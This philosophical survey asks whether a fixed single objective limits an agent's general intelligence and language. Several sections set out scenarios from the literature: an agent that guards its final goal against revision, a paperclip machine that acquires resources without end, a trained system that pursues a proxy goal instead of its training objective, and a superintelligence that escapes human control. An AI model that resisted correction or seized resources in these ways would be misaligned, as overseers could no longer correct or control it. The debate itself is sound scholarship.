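# Whether a fixed single objective limits an agent's general intelligence and command of language

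## What the claim says and how it can be read

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent with one fixed objective can be generally intelligent, and whether it can command a language. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a person or a program. General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including kinds the agent has not met before. A fixed single objective is one standard of success that does not change while the agent learns or acts. Sceptics hold that such an objective prevents or at least limits general intelligence, and that the agent's use of words does not amount to speaking a language. Their opponents reply that pursuing one objective in a rich enough world produces both abilities.

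In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the stock example of an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. On his view, nothing in that goal prevents the AI from proving a theorem or holding a conversation. It would have reason to prove a theorem about bending wire if that saved steel, or to hold a conversation if that led to a delivery of materials. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of that skill could in principle go with more or less any goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible. It leaves open how a machine with such a goal would become intelligent, and a good part of the dispute is about that.

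The word "objective" can mean several things. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total. A training objective is the quantity a learning process uses to adjust a system. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is what it pursues because it serves another goal. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and the theorem about wire are subgoals. Even a very small final goal can generate many subgoals. Bostrom points out that a machine meant to make just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever to recheck that it had made 32, if doing so had no downside for it.

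*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why a system's training objective should be distinguished from its final goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself pursues no goal. A trained system may likewise pursue no goal, or it may search for plans that score well by a standard of its own, which can differ from the training objective. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door during training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would do equally well in training, but only the first would still head for the doors if they were blue.

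### Four readings

The claim that a fixed single objective limits an agent can therefore mean at least four things:

- Training on one objective limits a system, whatever the finished system goes on to pursue.
- Having one final goal limits an agent, because most of what there is to know and do has no bearing on that goal.
- Being unable to revise its goals limits an agent, however many goals it has.
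- Expressing the goal as one number limits an agent, because the things it should care about do not reduce to a single scale.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) makes the claim about revising objectives. He argues that thinking is a search with no predetermined objective, and that objectives are themselves ideas that a thinker creates and improves along the way. He contrasts this with chess engines, writing that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to its "immutable goal". A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent another game. Like most writers on the question, Deutsch does not keep to one reading. He also makes the claim about training, since he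 thinks that programmers who want to create a general intelligence will have to give up training towards a testable objective, though he finds that technique useful for other purposes.

The objection to using a single number is separate from the objection to fixing the objective. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique of reinforcement learning, gives the example of a kitchen robot that has to trade off conflicting objectives when time is short. It argues that, except in trivial cases, a real-world agent's rewards have several dimensions. Someone who accepts this might be satisfied with replacing a scalar reward (one number) with a vector reward (a list with one number for each objective). Deutsch would still object, because the list would be fixed.

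A fixed goal can also mean either one that an agent cannot revise or one that it can revise but does not. Bostrom argues that an agent will usually protect its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, but will change its subgoals freely as it learns. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its values to gain others' trust. The paperclip machine might be able to rewrite its goal but see no reason to. It is unclear whether such a machine would satisfy Deutsch, who asks for a mind to which every idea is open, because it can consider changing its goal but will reliably decide against it.

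Five cases show how far the readings come apart.

| | One training objective? | One final goal? | Unable to revise it? | Goal is one number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, or one design target | Yes, winning | Yes | Yes |
| Squirrel | Natural selection, by analogy | Doubtful | Probably | Disputed |
| Paperclip machine | Left open | Yes | Perhaps able, but unwilling | Yes, a count |
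| Language model | One at first, often others later | Perhaps none | Unclear | In training, yes |
| Human being | Natural selection, by analogy | No | No | Disputed |

The chess program is narrow and fits all four readings, so we can't tell from it which of the four properties makes it narrow. Its environment also contains only chess, which may fully explain its narrowness. The squirrel's row is doubtful because defenders of single rewards describe the squirrel as seeking only food, while a biologist might add safety and mates.

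Human beings are a possible counterexample to the claim about training. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as selecting by one criterion, roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism leaves, yet producing brains with quite different aims. People who decide not to have children, for example, act against the criterion that shaped them. If evolution counts as training on one objective, then one objective has already produced a general intelligence that talks. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, though, and I would not rely much on it alone. The human case is more straightforward on the question of revising objectives. As Bostrom observes, a person may decide to have a child they do not yet value for its own sake, expecting that they will come to.

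A language model first learns to produce text through next-token prediction, which means predicting the next piece of text in human writing. Developers usually add further training, often with rewards. Whether the resulting model has any final goal is an open question. The broad abilities of language models are therefore evidence about what training on one objective can produce, but much weaker evidence about agents that have one final goal.

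### A measure of general intelligence

The best-known attempt to make general intelligence exact comes from Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is whatever the agent faces, from tic-tac-toe to a whole world. Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

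Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here Υ is the agent's score, and π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. μ is one environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's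 razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it gets high reward in one environment that carries little weight and little reward anywhere else. In the longer version of the work, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

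Υ works better as a definition to debate than as a test. Nobody can calculate it, because no program can compute K in general. The score also depends on the choice of reference computer, a problem that Jan Leike and Hutter examine in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of at most about 100 bits determine almost all of the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

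Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also favours one side of the argument. They considered building a known goal into the agent, but chose a reward signal instead because a built-in goal would limit each agent to just that one. They concede that the agent's goal is still "in a sense" fixed, since it always maximises reward, but they deny that this is limiting, because anything can be the cause of reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The highest possible score on their measure belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that does nothing except maximise expected reward. Anyone who accepts the measure therefore accepts that a perfect general intelligence could have one unchanging goal, expressed as one number. Deutsch's supporters have to reject the definition before they can win the argument. They have some support from *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which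 builds on the measure and assumes a numerical reward for practicality, but calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals.

### Cannot, or has no reason to

Each environment in the sum has its own reward, but the paperclip machine pursues only paperclips. In an environment that rewards proofs, it will prove nothing and earn the same reward as an agent that can't prove anything. The measure therefore depends on an agent's willingness to pursue each reward as well as its ability to earn it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that its definition covers only agents that value the environment's reward and nothing else, so strictly speaking the paperclip machine has no score.

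*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image in which all rewards change sign, and every agent has a twin that acts as the agent would if the sign of every reward were flipped. The twin's total reward in the mirror image is the negative of the agent's total reward in the original environment. If the reference computer gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, the twin's overall score is therefore the negative of the agent's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own twin, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero, however clever it is.

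An agent that seeks out punishment scores below zero, which looks odd. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false IQ test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They suggest the absolute value of the score as an equally valid measure, which credits an agent for consistently pushing rewards up or down. The punishment-seeking agent then scores above zero, but an agent indifferent to reward still scores zero.

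A better way to tell whether an agent cannot solve a problem or has no reason to solve it is to give it a reason. We could offer the paperclip machine a tonne of steel for every proof and give it time to learn. If it still produces no proofs, it lacks the ability, and the sceptic has a case. Otherwise, it lacked only a motive. The machine needs time to learn because a lack of motive can turn into a lack of ability. Bostrom remarks that an agent's goals and situation determine which cognitive abilities are useful, and gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. So a sceptic should say whether the claim is that a fixed goal leaves an agent without an ability today, or the much stronger claim that it stops the agent from ever acquiring one.

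### Why language comes into it

This argument has linked general intelligence and language since Descartes. In part five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a human being from a machine that looked exactly like one. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words in varied ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others. He thought reason was a universal instrument that works in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and no machine could hold enough of these arrangements for every situation in life.

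Both of Descartes's tests check for an ability with no preset range. A conversation can turn to any subject, so prepared replies run out, just as prepared actions do. But Descartes was writing about fixed mechanisms, not fixed goals. The modern claim needs a further argument that a fixed goal is limiting in the same way, because an agent with a single fixed goal may still have an unlimited variety of ways to pursue it.

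A system could also pass the conversation test in two ways. It could imitate language, producing the words a speaker would be likely to produce, or it could use language, choosing words for their meaning and their effect on a listener. *Universal Intelligence* dismisses any "understanding" that has no measurable effect as being of no practical concern, so to Legg and Hutter the difference would matter only where it showed in performance. The paperclip machine, haggling with a steel merchant, would at least be choosing its words for their effect on him. Next-token prediction rewards only likely words, though a system trained that way may, like the agent in the maze, have learned something other than what its training objective describes.

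## The view that a general intelligence must be able to change its goals

Deutsch objects to any goal that the thinker cannot criticise and replace. A broader goal would therefore not satisfy him, though it might satisfy a sceptic who objects only that paperclips are too narrow a goal. Others, such as the biologist Johannes Jaeger, also think that setting its own goals is part of what separates a real agent from a program. If they are right, giving the paperclip machine a richer goal or a richer world would not make it a general intelligence.

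### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch builds on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking means creating new explanations. Choosing among existing explanations is not enough, because someone has to come up with them first.
2. Every thinker, human or artificial, does this by guessing and criticising. No test can certify an explanation as true, or even as probably true, so the search has no predetermined target.
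3. Objectives are among the guesses, so they are open to criticism too.
4. A program that works towards one fixed criterion succeeds by ignoring whatever is unlikely to meet it, so most ideas are closed to it.
5. A general intelligence must be open to every idea, so such a program cannot be one.

Deutsch's example of thinking is imitation among early humans. To copy someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and fills it with dry kindling, a learner has to guess what that person is trying to achieve. Deutsch believes that children learn language the same way, by guessing what speakers mean and correcting the guesses. If so, a mind that could not guess freely could not learn to talk either.

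His chess example is meant to show how a fixed criterion rules out ideas. The tree of possible continuations from any position is finite but far too big to search, so programmers have to limit which ones the program examines. A general intelligence might learn chess through thoughts that the program's designers excluded. It might get better because it enjoys playing, borrow an idea from another of its interests, or even try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, as grandmasters occasionally do.

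The chess program does lack those thoughts, but its world contains only chess, so the idea of an amusing position could not occur to it whatever its goal was. An agent that lived in our world and cared only about winning at chess would have reason to study its opponents' habits, and it might play amusing positions if they unsettled people. The chess example combines two separate limits, one on the ideas an agent can consider and one on what ultimately matters to it when it acts.

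Deutsch could answer that an agent's final goal affects how well it thinks. An agent that rates each explanation by the paperclips it would yield does not judge whether the explanation is good, and it may drop a promising theory that has no visible use. But an agent that understood that such theories can prove useful later would have a reason to pursue some of them out of curiosity, much as a company that seeks only profit may fund research with no product in view. It is unclear whether an agent with one goal would ever learn to do that, and the chess example does not help answer the question.

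### The evidence from prehistory

Deutsch also claims that the more a person's creativity is forced into "a monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. This is a claim about performance, so it would matter even if the rest of his argument failed. The only evidence he gives is the near stasis of prehistory. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation but hardly innovated. He infers that their societies suppressed innovation by training children to be so obedient that, as adults, they could not even consider doing anything new. In his account, everyone in these societies had the same aspiration, to avoid punishments and get rewards.

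The fact that ancient tools changed slowly does not explain why. In a footnote, Deutsch addresses one rival explanation, that progress depends on population size. He replies that population has never been the biggest factor. His example is ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time, but one literate city is weak evidence about small bands of hunter-gatherers.

Even if Deutsch is right about the suppression, it was not the same as having a single goal. On his account, people learned to feel dread and revulsion at any novel behaviour. The paperclip machine has no such aversion and would adopt a new way of bending wire. A ban on new methods would make people worse at solving problems however many goals they had. To support his claim, Deutsch would need to compare agents that are equally free to try new methods but differ in whether they can revise their aims. He doesn't offer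 such a comparison, and he doubts that testing helps create a general intelligence.

### Whether intelligence includes reflecting on goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a similar view by examining the argument that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human, might wipe out humanity. The argument's first premise is that such an AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that the first is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so an AI that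 exceeded humans in every respect should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon also ask how a purely instrumental intelligence would ever get beyond its original task. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a chess computer that realises it could win more games if it had more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. To realise this, the computer has to consider what might be relevant beyond the board. Müller and Cannon wonder why a machine that can do this would not also consider its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit seems arbitrary.

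One of their illustrations weakens their case, though. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general never questions whether to win the war, and only revises her subgoals to suit that fixed aim, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player could consider anything that we can. But more intelligence does not always make a conclusion easier to reach, since an intelligent agent is less likely to conclude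 that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, because the agent would not lose any games as a result. The machine could also agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and carry on regardless, because it does not care about the commandments.

The philosopher Dung reaches the same conclusion in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, pointing out that Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and know exactly what it ought to do, yet have no motive to do it. It could probably also reconsider its goal, but would have no motive to change it.

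Humans change their final goals, so Dung needs to explain why an AI would be different. He first suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise either. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food, and most of what people live for has little to do with such drives. He also suggests that AI systems may be a different kind of creature, since developers set the reward from outside and the system's reasoning does not affect it. That is more plausible, but it assumes that the reward is the system's final goal. A trained system may end up pursuing something else, as the agent that learned to head for red doors illustrates.

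A criticism might move even the Go player if three conditions set out by Häggström all hold: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. The last condition is a version of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 percent rejected it or leaned against it.

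Dung argues that internalism would not help anyway. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. Internalists do not usually deny this. They say that she is not making real moral judgements, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without meaning it or without full competence. A superintelligence could likewise declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone.

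If internalists are right, a machine that can be motivated only by paperclips cannot mean "ought" in the moral sense, a consequence Dung does not pursue. The machine's goal would then limit its command of language, as the sceptics claim. But the limit would cover only moral words and others that work like them, and it might never show in what the machine said.

### The argument that goals protect themselves

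Häggström works through the claim, which Omohundro and Bostrom both make, that an agent will usually protect its final goal. He imagines a paperclip machine wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs some criterion for what makes one goal better than another. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips. If we call that number U, the machine will keep its goal whenever

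E[U | keep the goal] > E[U | switch to ecosystems],

where E stands for the expected amount, given the choice. A future self that cares about ecosystems will make fewer paperclips, so the inequality usually holds and the machine stays as it is. By the standard of the goal it has now, switching would be irrational.

The inequality can also go the other way. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that can read the machine's source code captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the example depends on how the machine makes decisions, since one controversial theory of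 rational choice is partly designed to resist blackmail. A machine physically unable to rewrite its goal would lose the heap. This inability can therefore be a handicap, but only when other agents can see the goal and respond to it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for this reason, its final goal had never been to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The same reasoning would also let us say that someone who gives up politics for family life was always pursuing the single goal of doing whatever seemed most worthwhile. If every change of mind counts as serving a fixed goal,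 then having a fixed goal is compatible with any change of mind and cannot limit anyone.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) calls the reasoning behind the inequality the "finality argument" and thinks that it fails. He wants to show that an AI could be autonomous in Kant's sense, deciding for itself what its goals are. His first objection is that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something still counts as a paperclip if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. Stating the goal in technical terms would not solve the problem, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If we found an old instruction to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought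 burning materials gave off, we would have to decide whether to ignore it or to guess what its writers would have wanted had they known better.

This is a good objection to the idea that fixing a goal's wording fixes what an agent will do, but it also counts against Deutsch. If a machine has to understand the world to know what its goal requires, the goal gives it a reason to think about many things, including what paperclips are for. The objection applies less well to a goal that is just a measurement. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, distinguishes the fixed measurable quantity that often passes for a goal in AI from a goal in the more abstract sense. A machine built to raise the number on a counter has much less to interpret, although it would be pursuing the number rather than paperclips.

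Totschnig's second objection is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, so it would abandon a goal that served none and adopt one it considered valid. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. His argument isn't the refutation he calls it in a footnote, because he assumes that an agent will stop pursuing a goal once it sees that nothing justifies it, which Häggström and Dung deny. Although some people give up a project when they no longer see its point, others keep smoking for decades after they stop defending the habit.

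Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist, has a different complaint about Totschnig. He suspects that people who discuss future AI feel obliged to project some human self-image onto it. Totschnig objects that others have projected an image of today's machines when they should have used our own general intelligence. Segerdahl questions whether it is meaningful to look for the right image at all. We have only one example of a general intelligence that revises its goals, so it is hard to tell whether revising them is part of being intelligent or just part of being human.

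### Why a capable system would have a fixed goal at all

The finality argument applies only to agents that already have a final goal and judge everything by it. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks why anyone expects artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to be like that. Writers on AI risk tend to imagine a "wrapper", an outermost loop that has one permanent goal and selects which of the system's abilities to use and when. The wrapper does not supply those abilities. An instruction to maximise paperclips contains no information about how to win at chess, so a system that plays well must have a separate routine for it. Humans have no wrapper, yet we can plan and reason about almost anything, and we became far more capable than other apes. We also often welcome changes in our goals.

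If this is right, a general intelligence does not need a fixed goal. It does not follow that a fixed goal would prevent general intelligence, and nostalgebraist does not think it would. The follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), describes a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and a branch of theoretical physics at thirty. In a wrapper-mind, everything would mature except the goal, so abilities developed over millions of years would still serve an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. nostalgebraist and Deutsch both dislike fixed goals, but they make opposite predictions about what an agent with one could do. nostalgebraist finds such a mind terrifying because it would be extremely capable, whereas Deutsch thinks a monomaniac is bad at dealing with the unexpected, which he considers fortunate for civilisation.

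The best reply to nostalgebraist's question is that goals may become fixed over time even if they do not start that way. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or look for a cure, and the werewolf has similar reasons to get rid of human Alice. They might also commit to a compromise to avoid wasting effort undoing each other's work. Either way, both would prefer a stable goal to an endless struggle. The same would be true of an AI whose goals kept changing, once it was capable enough to stabilize them. Another reply is that the fixed goal is partly a simplification. An agent with shifting goals would still want resources and safety, but it is easier to prove things about an agent whose goal is fixed.

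A later reviewer of *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* doubts that the pull towards a fixed goal is strong. The reviewer argues that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans are automatically strategic, and expects what a system learns to depend much more on its training data. Some defenders of wrapper-minds argue that training towards a result will select for systems that pursue it. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* replies that a clever agent that cared only about something correlated with the result would do just as well in training, and adds that we should not assume wrapper-minds are a natural structure for thinking. None of these people suggests that a fixed goal would make a mind less general. If the werewolf argument is right, agents become more likely to fix their goals as they become more capable.

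### Thinking about a goal without changing it

An engineer could keep a machine's goal fixed either by preventing it from having certain thoughts or by letting it think anything but ensuring that only paperclips motivate it to act. Many of the sceptics' objections apply only to the first method. For example, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post, argues that an agent that cannot ask why it is doing something has a blind spot. Because a general intelligence applies what it learns in one field to others, the blind spot might damage its thinking elsewhere in ways that are hard to predict. This seems plausible, since a machine that could not think about whether goals are worth having would struggle to predict, or even talk to, a steel merchant who was wondering whether to leave the trade.

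But the finality argument holds even if the paperclip machine can think about anything. To reject ecosystem preservation, the machine has to compare it with its present goal and predict what it would do after switching. If we offered it a tonne of steel for the best possible criticism of making paperclips as a purpose in life, its fixed goal would not stop it from reading moral philosophy and writing a very good one. It could also advise people on their careers for a fee. The only thing it could not do is look for a better goal for itself by some standard other than paperclips.

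Deutsch treats seeking a better goal as the capability that defines a general intelligence, so a machine with a fixed goal fails by his definition. One reply to *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* objects that most people use the term for an AI that can solve many problems in many environments. By that definition, there is at most one kind of problem the machine can't solve, and people disagree about whether choosing an ultimate goal is a problem with a correct answer. The post's author responds that an army of robots with general intelligence would beat an army of specialised ones. That is probably true, but it compares general machines with narrow ones and doesn't show that a general machine must be able to change its goals.

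Sceptics have a better argument based on how abilities develop. People may learn to criticise ideas well partly because criticism sometimes changes their own minds. If so, an agent that had never been persuaded to want something new might never become a good critic. Dung discusses a related hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. It might then be difficult to remove one ability without damaging the other. Railton bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but that evidence is about human brains, and psychopaths do not have a single unchangeable goal. Railton also does not claim that every possible superintelligence would have to be moral.

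According to Dung, critics of Bostrom's thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He sees some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, because developers can train a system to earn almost any reward very well, even one given for moving in circles forever in a video game. Video games are much simpler than the world, though, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also train a system to handle a broad range of complex, real-world tasks.

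## The view that narrow or single-number goals cannot produce breadth

A sceptic who accepts that an agent's goal may be permanent can still object that the goal is too narrow, that someone else chose it, or that it reduces too many things to one number. To address these objections, an engineer might respectively widen the goal, find a way for the agent to form its own goals, or replace the scalar reward with a vector.

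### Goals that cover only a chessboard

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) ask whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any human, could become a general agent just by getting cleverer. A general agent, in their sense, can act in many different kinds of situation. A dog is a general agent despite its modest intelligence, while AlphaZero is highly intelligent only at board games.

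They start from a standard philosophical account on which action requires both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and improving the map does not give a traveller anywhere to go. To desire something, on their definition, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, so a machine can have desires without feeling anything. Their argument then runs as follows:

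1. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world. It can find out whether it is raining by looking out of the window.
2. The world cannot teach it new desires in the same way. An agent comes to want rain only if it already wants something connected with rain.
3. A new desire therefore comes either from an old one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. A desire that comes from an old one is never wider than its source. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to a desire to make paperclips.
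5. An agent whose desires all concern a chessboard will therefore remain a specialist, however good at chess it becomes.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. It usually does so by combining with beliefs to form new desires, as when a hungry rabbit notices some salad and wants to eat it. They consider the desire to make as many paperclips as possible very productive. A machine with that desire would want to learn chess if it thought that beating AlphaZero would lead to more paperclips. They also imagine Iron Ore AI, a machine that wants only to turn iron ore into pig iron and starts with little intelligence and few beliefs. It learns that there is ore under people's homes and that the people will resent being moved. Jebari and Lundborg doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but they compare it to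 a dog, a very general agent held back only by low intelligence. On their account, then, AlphaZero is limited by the scope of its goal. The paperclip machine also has a single goal, and they do not think this would stop it from being general.

A small change in a goal can greatly change its scope. AlphaZero's goal is to reach winning positions on a digital board. Jebari and Lundborg point out that a program whose goal was to win chess matches would, with the right beliefs, try to convince people to play against it. It would then have a reason to learn to talk, and AlphaZero has no such reason.

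The fourth step is nearly true by definition, because a desire's productivity includes everything that the desires it leads to can do. The argument therefore depends on AlphaZero's desire being as narrow as Jebari and Lundborg say. But by their definition of desire, an agent that wanted a winning position would offer its opponent a bribe if it believed this would work. Perhaps AlphaZero offers no bribes only because its world, like that of Deutsch's chess engines, contains nothing but the game. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that AlphaZero only wants positions it reaches by legal moves on one particular board, but this builds the limits of the program's world into the description of what it wants.

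*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* disputes the third step. If desires come only from other desires, it is hard to explain how an agent gets its first desire in any domain. Training can supply one. An AI that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win, in whatever sense a program wants anything, because an optimisation process has adjusted its parameters. Jebari and Lundborg can call this process an outside influence, like natural selection. But we could also regard the player and the process that adjusts it as one agent, which would then have become more general from within. The abstract of the published version of Jebari and Lundborg's paper limits their conclusion to what an agent can achieve by improving itself, and allows that humans could in principle create a general agent. The argument therefore does not show that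 training on one objective must produce a specialist, wherever we draw the boundary of the agent.

*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* also objects to how Jebari and Lundborg use the word "intelligence". They quote Legg and Hutter as defining it by an agent's ability to achieve "its goals", but the original refers to goals in general. If "its" is included, a rock that had the goal of behaving like a rock would count as superintelligent. A commenter on the reply still finds the idea of productive desires useful, and compares a robot whose code makes it twitch with one that tries to twitch as often as it can before something destroys it. Only the second robot has a reason to protect itself.

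### Goals that an agent sets for itself

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that a general intelligence must be able to choose its own goals and that only organisms can do this. They adopt a list of seven characteristics of general intelligence, one of which is defining and adjusting goals autonomously. Anyone who accepts the list has already agreed that an agent with preset goals falls short, including the paperclip machine, whose goal was set by its builder. They also think such an agent would be worse at solving problems, which is the more interesting claim.

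Their argument is based on "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that an agent meets while pursuing its goals. A paperclip can hold papers together, but it can also reset a router, pick a simple lock or hang up a Christmas decoration. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on who has the paperclip, what they want and what else is within reach. Roli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot find and exploit new uses, whereas organisms improvise all the time. They illustrate this flexibility with a riddle that looks like an algebra problem but is solved by counting the closed loops in the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. Solving it requires seeing the digits as drawings rather than quantities.

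They trace this ability to autopoiesis, the property by which a living thing constantly builds and repairs its own parts, and so has needs and things to want. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and that nobody gave it this goal. In his view, an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when they are as loose as finding patterns in a huge body of text in order to complete phrases. He also thinks that algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading. *Naturalizing relevance realization* makes the stronger claim that an algorithm cannot identify or solve any problem that the rules of its small world do not already encode, explicitly or implicitly.

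The best reply is that a program can find a new use for an object without a list of uses, provided it has information about what things do, for example that steel wire is thin, stiff and easy to bend, and some way to tell whether a plan has worked. A robot that has to press a recessed button could then try any thin, stiff object within reach. Its programmers would have fixed the test of success but not the method. The same reasoning applies to an example in *Emergence of Organisms*, a related article, in which a floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit some bumps in the floor. Because the bumps are near the charging sockets, the robot can now recharge sooner. No designer planned this, but if the robot received a reward for a full battery and could learn, it might start to seek out the bumps. It would then have found a new use for part of its own body while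 pursuing a goal that someone else gave it.

The word "implicitly" is also a problem for the stronger claim. A program's learning rule implicitly encodes whatever the program could learn from any data, in the same sense that a newborn's brain implicitly encodes whatever the child could learn from any upbringing. Without an independent way to tell what a set of rules implicitly contains, the claim applies to children as much as to programs.

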